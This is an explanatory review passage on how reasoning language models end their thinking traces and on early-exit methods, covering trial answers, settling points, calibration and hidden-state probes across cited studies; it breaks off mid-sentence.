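# How reasoning models stop thinking, and methods that stop them earlier

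## How a reasoning trace ends

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. The intermediate text, called the *reasoning trace*, sits between an opening marker and a closing marker, the *end-of-thinking token*. The response to the user comes after that token. A trace can run from about a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands, and whoever runs the model pays for all of them. Often the model keeps writing well after its answer has stopped changing. Researchers who study stopping try to measure this extra text, explain it, and cut it without losing correct answers.

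### One token at a time

A language model produces text by repeating one operation. It takes in everything so far, question and trace alike, and computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The scores become probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Software draws one token, appends it to the text, and the operation starts again. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a temperature of 0.6 for the thinking mode of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and limits each draw to at most the twenty most likely tokens.

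The end-of-thinking token is one entry in this vocabulary. In Qwen3-32B it is number 151668, according to the usage code on the page for *Qwen3 32B FP4*, a compressed copy of the model. The token gets a score at every position, and the trace ends when the model draws it. The model could instead draw a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes as cues for checking and changing course. Suppose, for illustration, that after a calculation the end-of-thinking token has a probability of 0.3 and "Wait" has 0.6. About three runs in ten would stop there and six would go on to check the work, so the same question can produce traces of different lengths.

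*ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents the whole output as a single sequence: opening marker, reasoning, closing marker, conclusion. The same network generates the reasoning and the conclusion, but it does not always generate the opening marker. For the Laguna models, the chat template (fixed text that software wraps around the user's question) supplies that marker, and the model can then close the reasoning block immediately or continue it (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026).

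Reasoning models have no separate module that determines when to stop, but engineers can build one. *Schema-Anchored Latent Reasoning for Semantic Parsing-Based Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that reasons in vectors instead of words, with a "termination head" that computes a stopping probability after each step. The system learns when to stop from training labels that mark every needed step "continue" and the state after the last one "stop".

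Ordinary reasoning models get no such lesson, because their training mostly rewards the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the plainest recipe, for an experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each output earned one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for putting the reasoning between the markers. Nothing constrained the reasoning itself. The training sampled 16 outputs per question, compared each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group,

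$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and made outputs with a positive $A_i$ more probable. If all 16 use the markers properly and four answer correctly, each correct output gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A correct output of 500 tokens and a correct output of 5,000 both get 1.73. Length matters only at the limit, since an output that runs out of room before answering cannot earn the reward for accuracy. Traces grew steadily over the training, and both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

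Qwen3 is trained in more stages. It first learns from example traces, which can also teach it by imitation where traces tend to end. It then goes through reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, and a later stage rewards consistent use of the markers, among many other things. Training still gives little or no direct reward for when the model closes the trace. All this explains how a trace comes to end, but not what raises the closing token's score at one position rather than another.

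### The model's own token, an inserted token, a length cap

A model can end its own reasoning trace by generating the closing token, or software can insert the token. Qwen3, for example, lets the user set a thinking budget. When the trace reaches that length, the software adds a sentence about limited time and then the closing token, and the model answers from the reasoning it has so far. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the model was not explicitly trained to answer from incomplete reasoning, but gained the ability from being trained to answer both with and without thinking.

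vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, a documentation page for a program that serves language models, describes the same kind of budget for several model families. At the limit vLLM masks the token scores and raises those of the closing marker, which forces the next draw. The finished text then looks like text that the model closed by itself, so a reader of the transcript cannot always tell who ended it.

*Early exit* means ending a trace before the model would have ended it. The insertion point may depend on the question, or it may be set by a *static budget*, which is the same maximum for all questions. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) reports that some models keep reasoning after the insertion, in the space meant for the answer. A tight budget can also lower the success rate. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams must take correct actions on a changing bomb, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded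 in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap.

If generation reaches a cap on total output during the reasoning, the text breaks off with no closing marker and no response. The usage code for Qwen3-32B allows up to 32,768 new tokens and finds the response by searching for the closing marker. If the marker is missing, the code treats the entire unfinished trace as the response.

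Small models can run into such limits often. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, reports that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never wrote the closing marker on a non-trivial fraction of prompts and reasoned until no room remained. Without a budget, the two models scored near zero, so the Mellum 2 developers gave every thinking model they tested a budget of 32,000 tokens. They suspect the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, but they have no firm explanation. Unclosed traces are rarer in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026), which tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Across 15 model-benchmark pairings, between 0 and 7.7% of traces hit caps of 8,192 to 16,384 tokens.

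Asking for a shorter trace in the prompt does not reliably control its length. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens in the prompt and told it to take them very seriously, but the traces did not keep to them.

"Early exit" also has an older meaning. A neural network processes its input through a stack of layers, and engineers have long attached small classifiers to the middle layers so that the network can skip the remaining layers on easy inputs. This reduces the computation in a single pass through the network, whereas early exit from a reasoning trace reduces the number of tokens generated and still runs every layer for each one.

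### Allen's age

In one example from their comparison of stopping rules, Dong and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and total 162, and asked for Allen's age ten years from now. The ratio has 18 parts, so each part is 162 / 18 = 9 years. Allen is therefore 11 × 9 = 99 today and will be 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens and answered correctly.

The researchers found out what the model would have answered sooner by copying the trace up to a chosen token, adding the closing marker and the words "Final answer:", and letting the model complete the line, taking the most probable token each time. This completion is a *trial answer* (also called a forced or provisional answer). The original trace is unchanged and can continue.

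| Reasoning tokens before the cut | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The early 99 is a natural slip because it is Allen's age today, the last number before the final addition, and most of the problem's wording seems to lead up to that question. The 112 matches no step of the correct calculation. The 119 is 109 plus another ten, though the model may have reached it another way.

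The *settling point* is the earliest point after which the trial answer no longer changes. Here the answer stays the same from token 512 on, so the settling point appears to lie after token 384 and no later than token 512, judging from only seven samples. The settled answer is correct in this case, but a model can also settle on a wrong one, and studies differ on whether they count only correct answers.

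Stopping at 256 tokens would have returned 112, a wrong answer to a question that full reasoning gets right. The *lost-correct risk* is the share of all questions that full reasoning gets right but an early exit gets wrong. Stopping at 512 tokens would have returned 109 and used 517 tokens, including 5 for the answer. That is 51% fewer than the 1,065 tokens used by the full trace and its 5-token answer.

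Nothing in the trace at token 512 marks it as the place to stop. A rule that stops as soon as two successive trial answers agree would have stopped at 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99. A stricter rule that waits for three matching answers in a row would have stopped at 1,024 tokens with the right answer, but it would have saved fewer than ten tokens in all, after counting the four or five tokens that each trial answer takes. This example is not unusual. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues found that 71% of trial answers already matched the final one halfway through the trace.

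### Where "overthinking" comes from

The term took hold with *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study of the first o1-like models. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, one of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote 901 tokens containing 13 separate solutions. The first solution was correct and complete after 39 tokens. The rest included counting objects, checking by subtraction, and converting to binary and Roman numerals. On average, the o1-like models used 1,953% more tokens on this question than conventional models did.

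The same pattern held on three sets of mathematics problems. When a response contained the correct answer, the first solution reached it more than 92% of the time, and that solution generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. Responses to easy problems contained more solutions than responses to hard ones, although responses to harder problems were longer overall. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of one benchmark and 3.0 on the two hardest. The second solution tended to repeat the first one's method as a check, and the third was more likely to try a new one.

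These figures were calculated after the fact, using the known correct answers. In up to 8% of cases, only a later attempt reached the correct answer, and a rule that always stops after the first attempt would lose those.

Later work uses the term "overthinking" more broadly. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) applies it to thinking tokens that bring little or no gain, on any subject. The term is most useful when it means continuing to reason after further reasoning has stopped improving the answer, as in roughly the second half of the trace about Allen's age. Models can also make the opposite mistake, which *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) calls underthinking. On hard mathematics problems, models dropped promising approaches too soon. They also switched approaches more often in wrong responses, so a long trace isn't necessarily a thorough one.

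### Signals that a rule could read

Trial answers are one source of evidence about whether to stop. Another lies inside the network. At each token, every layer computes a vector of numbers, the *hidden state*, and passes it on to the next layer; the last layer's vector yields the token scores. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a hidden state $h$, for example whether the current trial answer is correct. A common form is logistic regression,

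$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from examples with known labels. A successful probe shows that the hidden state carries the information. Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter.

*Confidence* is a number taken as the probability that an answer is right. It may come from a probe or from the model's own token probabilities. If the three digits of "109" have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, their product gives a confidence of 0.68. *Calibration* is the agreement between such numbers and the facts: of all answers with confidence near 0.7, about 70% should be correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*. One sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

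$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose 100 answers have confidence 0.9 and 70 of them are right, while another 100 have confidence 0.6 and 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the error is their average, 0.1.

The *AUC*, or area under the ROC curve, measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the score threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores have an expected AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

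A confidence score can have a perfect AUC and still be badly calibrated. If it gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, its AUC is perfect, but a rule that stops at 0.95 would accept every wrong answer. Calibration can also change along a single trace. *ThinkJev* (2026) is a method that reads a trace at several lengths from 0 to 2,048 tokens and again at its end. It fits a separate correction to the probabilities at each point, so that a confidence of 0.9 can mean the same after 128 tokens as after 2,048.

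## When the answer settles within a trace

The trial answers about Allen's age came from seven cuts in one trace. To find out how typical that trace is, researchers collect trial answers the same way from hundreds or thousands of finished traces and identify where each trace's answer stopped changing.

The spacing of the cuts affects the measured settling point. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) cut after every sentence. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) cut every 2,048 tokens in traces that averaged more than 10,000. Spacing that wide can place the settling point up to 2,048 tokens too late. It can also miss an answer that changes and changes back between two cuts, which would place the settling point too early. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which also cut after every sentence, found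 about three such temporary changes per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions, each lasting three sentences at most.

### Three definitions

Let $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the trial answers at successive cuts, with $a_n$ taken at the end of the trace, and let $a^*$ be the correct answer. Studies of "when the model had the answer" measure one of these:

- the *first correct answer*, the earliest cut $j$ with $a_j = a^*$;
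- the *settling point*, the earliest cut $j$ such that $a_k = a_n$ for every $k \ge j$, which is where the last change leaves the trial answer;
- the *stable correct answer*, the earliest cut $j$ such that $a_k = a^*$ for every $k \ge j$.

A Qwen3-4B trace in *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) shows the difference. The model was solving a pie-chart problem whose answer is 107 degrees. Its trial answer was 107 at token 1,235, changed to 106, and was 107 again from token 1,573 to the end. The first correct answer is at token 1,235, while the settling point and the stable correct answer are both at token 1,573. If the trace had ended on 106, it would still have a first correct answer and a settling point, but no stable correct answer.

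A model working on a new question has no answer key, so it cannot locate the first correct answer or the stable one. Finding the settling point doesn't require a key, but it does require the rest of the trace. At token 1,235, the answer 107 looks the same whether or not it will last. Brown and colleagues counted how often correct answers fail to last on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Of 12,013 correct trial answers, 851 (7%) were later followed by a wrong one. Those 851 came from 121 of the 457 traces that ever gave a correct trial answer, or about a quarter.

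The first correct answer is the most lenient of these measures, especially when researchers look for it in the text of the trace. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a model has to name the actress who voiced Nala in *The Lion King*. Early in the trace, the model mentions the correct name, Moira Kelly, as one of several guesses, but it rejects her in the next sentence and ends up with Julie Kavner.

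### Measurements

The best-known figures for when a trace first yields the correct answer come from a pilot experiment for DEER, a method that stops reasoning when the model is confident in a trial answer. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) split traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at words such as "Wait", kept the first 20% to 90% of the pieces, and had the model answer from those. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, about 75% of samples had at least one early exit that gave the correct answer, and 36.7% had one in the first half of the trace.

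The 36.7% figure represents only 11 of 30 samples. Testing many cuts also gives the model many chances to answer each question correctly, and it got at least three questions right only at an early exit and wrong at the end. Yang and colleagues calculated that exiting at the best point every time would reduce computation by 40% and raise accuracy by 11%, but choosing those points requires the answer key. Their results for a single fixed cut are easier to interpret. With 20% of its reasoning, the model kept 60.8% of the answers it had originally got right on MATH-500 and 35.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA offers four options, so blind guessing would have kept about 25%.

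Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, turned the first correct answer into a ratio, the *ratio of the first correct step*:

$$\text{RFCS} = \frac{\text{index of the first step with the correct answer}}{\text{total number of steps}}$$

In one example from MATH-500, a model derived the correct answer in 500 tokens and continued for another 452, so the answer came about 53% of the way through the trace. The researchers tested three models, counting each piece of text between line breaks as a step, and each model wrote surplus steps in more than half of its samples. Neither further training on mathematics nor using a stronger model reduced the surplus much. The researchers then searched for shorter traces that the same models could have written.

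The next table gives measurements that require the answer to last.

| Study | Model and questions | Point measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wang | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, mathematics | settling point | typically after 60% of sentences |
| Brown and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | stable correct answer | before the end in 87.8% of traces, at a median of 21% of the length |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, numeric answers | settling point | 43% of tokens come after it |
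| Lorup | Qwen3.5-9B, 1,276 hard problems | settling point | 54% of tokens come after it |
| Lorup | Qwen3.5-9B, 2,275 mixed problems | settling point | 64% of tokens come after it |

### Why the figures differ

Difficulty explains part of the spread. Liu and Wang ran one model on five sets of questions. On factual questions that need little reasoning, the answer most often settled right at the start of the trace. The most common settling point was around 80% of the way through for grade-school mathematics and MATH-500, and around 90% for GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024. Their headline figure for mathematics is 60%, so a good many traces must settle much earlier than the 80% peak. Models also keep generating after the answer settles on hard questions. Datta and colleagues found that 32% to 67% of tokens came after the last change of answer on three difficult benchmarks, including AIME 2026.

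Models also differ on the same questions. On MATH-500, the correct answer settled a median of 19% of the way through the trace for Qwen3-8B and 32% for a Nemotron model of the same size. Some models write longer traces, so the same amount of necessary work takes up a smaller fraction of the trace. On MATH-500 problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged about 2,000 tokens in Liu and Wang's tests, and Qwen3-4B averaged more than 4,000 in Brown and colleagues' tests.

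The share of tokens that come after the answer settles also depends on how traces are averaged. In Lorup's hard set, the median trace settled 35% of the way through, leaving 65% of the trace after that point. Across all tokens in the set, the share was 54%, because long traces contribute more tokens and tend to settle later. In traces that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, it was 36%.

Datta and colleagues' percentages seem to leave out traces whose answer never changed. When Qwen3-4B had to choose a software tool, its choice was the same at every cut in 98% of traces, including the cut before any reasoning. If all the tokens in those traces counted as coming after the last change, the share of such tokens would be near 100%, but the reported share is 41%. The percentages also depend on whether brief flips count as changes. If a new answer counts only once it has lasted for several sentences,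 the share on numeric questions rises from 43% to 52% for Qwen3-4B and from 51% to 70% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The form of the request also matters. Brown and colleagues allowed 16 tokens for a trial answer, which leaves almost no room for further reasoning. Yang and colleagues' pilot closed the trace and let the model write a full conclusion. Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, found that models often make up for an early cut by writing a longer response, so a correct answer may come partly from reasoning done after the cut. They therefore consider it too early to stop at the first correct answer, and prefer to stop once the response has become short and stays short.

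The surplus is much smaller when measured from a written conclusion than when measured with trial answers. Lorup searched the traces for phrases such as "the answer is" and found the earliest one after which every such statement agreed with the final answer. Only 5% to 11% of tokens came after it. So in most of the surplus found with trial answers, the model could already give its final answer but had not yet stated it as a conclusion.

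### The commitment boundary

A trial answer can stay the same while the model's confidence in it climbs from 0.3 to 0.95. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked both the answer and the confidence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic. They took a trial answer after each sentence $i$ and used the probability of its first token as the confidence $p_i$. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest rise:

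$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every trace has a largest rise, so this definition would find a boundary even if confidence grew smoothly. The evidence for a sudden change is the size of that rise. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On MATH-500, most of that model's confidence values were near either the level with no reasoning or the level after the full trace.

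These results, including the sharp jump, cover only questions on which reasoning made a large difference. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also had to discard traces in which two different answers began with the same token, as 49 and 420 can. That removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of gemma's traces on AIME 2025.

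The position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, a model may be confident in a different answer. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 688 tokens when this happened, and 306 when the model was confident only in its final answer.

Scalena and colleagues call the sentences after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they leave the probability of the final answer essentially unchanged, even when the model appears to reconsider. Sentences opened with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it, so a reader can't tell from those words whether the answer has settled.

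They tested the idea by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, shifting each chosen number up or down by 1 to 5. In one condition, the model had only the text up to the boundary, with some numbers changed. In the other, it had the whole trace, with numbers changed only after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives changes before the boundary | Answer survives changes after it |
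|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison favours that result because the model still had the earlier reasoning intact when the later numbers were wrong. Changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers (bottom right), which counts against reading "epiphenomenal" strictly, as having no effect on the answer. The later sentences usually don't change the answer because they agree with it, but they can change it when they disagree.

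Finding the boundary by trial answers takes one extra run of the model per sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on MATH-500 traces to recognise it from hidden states. The probe labels each sentence as having no confident answer yet, a confident answer that will change, or the final answer, and it signals an exit after two "final" labels in a row. It is better at detecting that an answer has settled than at locating exactly when. For gpt-oss-20b, it signalled too early in 6% of traces on MATH-500 and in 3% to 20% on the other sets. For Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, it was early in only 2% of traces but lagged behind the boundary by a median of 19% of the trace.

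Exits based on the probe beat cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b kept 89% of its full accuracy and saved 39% of its reasoning tokens when it stopped at the first "final" label. When it stopped after five in a row, it kept 98% and saved 26%. The abstract's figure of up to 55% saved comes from the other two models. Its "negligible impact" on performance doesn't hold on ZebraLogic, where gpt-oss-20b saved 6% of its tokens and its accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

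### Was the rest of the trace wasted?

By definition, the trial answer doesn't change after the settling point, but a decision to stop has to be made from the trace so far. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 traces have each reached a trial answer, and that another 1,000 tokens of checking in each would correct six wrong answers and spoil two right ones. The checking would look wasted afterwards in 92 traces, but nobody could know in advance which 92. Checking all 100 would use 100,000 tokens and yield four more correct answers overall. Whether that justifies the extra tokens depends on how valuable a correct answer is.

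In Lorup's data, stopping Qwen3.5-9B at each settling point, which can be identified only in hindsight, would have kept every answer while using 35% to 44% of the tokens. Without hindsight, stopping as soon as three trial answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the hard set and 2.4 on the mixed one. The settling point also depends on where the trace ends. When Lorup let the 213 hard-set traces that had hit the limit continue to a maximum of 80,000 tokens, the model gained 32 correct answers. Some of the answers it replaced may well have looked settled at the limit.

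Checking that doesn't change an answer can still be evidence that the answer is right. Lorup tried a rule that accepts a trace if its final answer matches its last two trial answers, and otherwise draws more traces and compares them. With Concise-9B, a version of the model trained to write shorter traces, the rule accepted the first trace on 83% of problems. Its accuracy was within one point of a method that always draws at least two traces, and it used 67% as many tokens. Stopping every trace when its answer settled would have left no later answers to compare. Scalena and colleagues similarly say of their own result that sentences which don't change the answer might still adjust the model's confidence or be useful later in a conversation.

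In other traces the extra reasoning really did buy nothing, or worse. Qwen3.5-9B's finished traces with wrong answers spent 59% of their tokens after the settling point, so the model went on at length without correcting the mistake. A different continuation from the same point might have corrected it. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures this without forcing an answer. The model continues $N$ times from the same cut $t$, and the *stability* of the original final answer $y$ is the share of continuations that reach it again:

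$$\text{stability}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[y^{(m)} = y\right]$$

Wrong answers were sometimes at least as stable as correct ones, and some were nearly fixed very early in the trace. A longer trace is then unlikely to help, but a rule that stops once the answer has settled will return the wrong answer.

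## What hidden states reveal before thinking ends

A probe reads hidden states that the model computes anyway, so unlike a trial answer, it needs no extra run of the model. Besides probes for the commitment boundary, researchers have trained probes to predict during a trace whether an answer is right or which answer the model will eventually give.

A model's answer should be easier to find in its hidden states than whether that answer is correct, because the hidden states must carry the answer at some point for the model to produce it. Correctness also depends on the world, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a model need not represent it at all. In experiments on small models without reasoning traces, hidden states improved on predictions from prompt features alone by at most about 3 percentage points for correctness, and by 7.4 points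 for whether the model would decline to answer or make something up.

### Is the answer right?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that reasoning models carry information about whether their answers are correct, in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They collected reasoning traces from five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and from QwQ-32B, on three sets of math problems and one of logic puzzles, KnowLogic. They split each trace into paragraphs and began a new *chunk* wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check".

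A separate language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then extracted the answer from each chunk that had one and judged whether it was correct. Chunks without an answer joined the nearest chunk that had one. Each chunk $i$ ended up with a label (right or wrong) and a vector $e_i$, the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token. The probe turns that vector into a probability that the answer is right:

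$$p_i = \sigma\bigl(\text{ReLU}(e_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\bigr)$$

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues tried many sizes for the middle layer and kept the smallest of the ten most accurate probes. In many cases that probe had no middle layer, which makes it a logistic regression. In those cases, a single weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers was enough to tell most right answers from wrong ones.

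Calibration was good on data similar to the training data, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 to 0.14 across the 24 pairings of model and data set. The paper's text, however, gives every value as below 0.1. The next table gives the AUC and calibration error for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, including results on data unlike the training data. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
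|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

Probes trained on mathematics did little better than chance on logic puzzles, with AUCs of 0.56 and 0.63. This is partly due to the puzzles themselves, since even a probe trained on them reached only 0.67. That probe still ranked mathematics answers fairly well, but its probabilities were far off. A threshold such as 0.85 would therefore correspond to a different rate of correct answers on each kind of question, even where the probe ranks answers well.

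The signal also appeared before the chunk's answer did. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79%, and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a chunk, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower just before the end. However, a classifier that called every chunk correct would do nearly as well as the peak, because about 77% of this model's MATH chunks contain a correct answer. The test traces also averaged about seven chunks each, so most chunks came after an earlier answer, perhaps the same one, and the probe may have been detecting that.

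### Replaying the traces with an exit

Zhang and colleagues next simulated using the probe to decide when R1-Distill-Llama-8B should stop on MATH. They went through the chunks of each trace in order, stopped at the first one where $p_i$ passed a threshold, and took that chunk's answer as final.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 88.6% | – |
| Exit at 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
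| Exit at 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

On a test set of 500 problems, the 0.4 points lost at a threshold of 0.85 is about two answers. At a threshold of 0.8, the probe reached 87.4% accuracy, while a rule that stops every trace after the same number of chunks reached roughly 82.5% with a similar number of tokens. So the probe was distinguishing traces that could stop early from those that could not.

The test replayed finished traces that Gemini had already split into chunks. A live rule would have to detect when a chunk ends as the model writes it, and whether the chunk contains an answer. It couldn't copy the original procedure exactly, because deciding whether a chunk without an answer should join the chunk before or after it can require text the model hasn't written yet.

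The replay also limited each trace to 10,000 tokens, which matters more on harder problems. When Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues reproduced the setup with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, 56.7% of the traces exceeded the limit (*On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, 2026).

### The attempt or just the question?

A probe can predict correctness well just by recognising easy questions, even if it has no information about how a particular attempt is going. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, and answers a hard one ten times and gets one right. A probe that gives every answer to the easy question the same high score, and every answer to the hard question the same low score, has an AUC of 0.90 across the 20 answers. Yet it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either question.

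In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025), Qwen3-8B answered 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH once each, and a linear probe used the last layer's hidden states to predict whether each answer would be correct. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.84 over all the problems, 0.77 among the easy ones and 0.72 among the hard ones. After 32 tokens, it was 0.84 among the easy problems and 0.76 among the hard ones.

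Some of the overall score evidently came from differences in problem difficulty, and the share may be larger than it appears, since difficulty still varies a good deal within each group. David also limited outputs to 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces were unfinished at that point. Some of the answers labeled wrong were probably just incomplete, so the probe may partly have been predicting length.

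With a single trace per question, no analysis can separate the question from the attempt. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows this by splitting the AUC in two. The AUC compares right answers with wrong ones in pairs. If $\lambda$ is the share of those pairs in which both answers are to the same question, then

$$\text{AUC} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

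In the example with 20 answers, $\lambda$ is 0.18, the AUC within questions is 0.5 and the AUC between questions is 0.99. With one trace per question, $\lambda$ is zero, so even a high overall AUC gives no information about the AUC within questions.

Bulut then rebuilt David's probe on public data, using 256 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for each of 128 MATH problems. After four tokens, the overall AUC was 0.849, close to David's 0.84. Bulut also compared attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts. There the AUC after four tokens was 0.496, no better than chance, and it stayed around chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens.

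A second result shows that problem difficulty alone can predict success well. On 192,315 outputs from DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted whether an attempt would succeed using only the results of the model's other attempts at the same problem. This predictor uses neither the question nor the trace, yet its AUC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes of reasoning outcomes.

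Early hidden states contained a little information about the attempt itself. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training the probe, the AUC within problems rose to 0.556 after 32 tokens and was between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Probes trained separately for each problem found a strong signal in only three of the 22 problems, all of which the model rarely got wrong. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones.

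None of this refutes Zhang and colleagues, whose probe reads the hidden state just after an answer, which is a more favourable moment. A single trace can also contain a wrong answer followed by a right one, and question difficulty can't explain a difference between those two. Bulut still predicts that comparing answers to the same question would weaken their results substantially.

The signal may also come from the wording of the trace. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. In an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything before the final-answer line. Kirin later found that 56% of the outputs already contained the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been scoring an answer that was already written.

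The new test on logic puzzles used only the first 48 tokens and left out outputs that stated an answer within them. The probe's AUC was 0.758, against 0.515 for a score based on the model's token probabilities. This gain shrank once Kirin allowed for difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as its length and number of proof steps, gave an AUC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone gave 0.683. Combining everything gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for that gain just includes zero.

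The probe scored the right answer higher than a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs. Question difficulty can't explain this result, but a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%. Much of the signal seems to have been how soon the answer came. The wrong answer came first in most pairs, and the probe did well on those pairs but barely better than chance on the rest. On GSM8K, it picked the right answer in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

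### Which answer is coming?

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained their probes to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond usually requires several steps of reasoning. At each point in a trace they compared three estimates of the final answer:

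- a probe's prediction from the hidden states so far;
- a trial answer from the model itself;
- the judgement of a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace so far and named the option the model seemed to have chosen, or "N/A" if the text didn't indicate one.

Their probe differs from Zhang and colleagues' in that it reads every token so far. An *attention probe* learns which tokens matter, averages the hidden states with those weights, and classifies the result. In its simplest form, with a learned vector $q$ and a learned matrix $W$,

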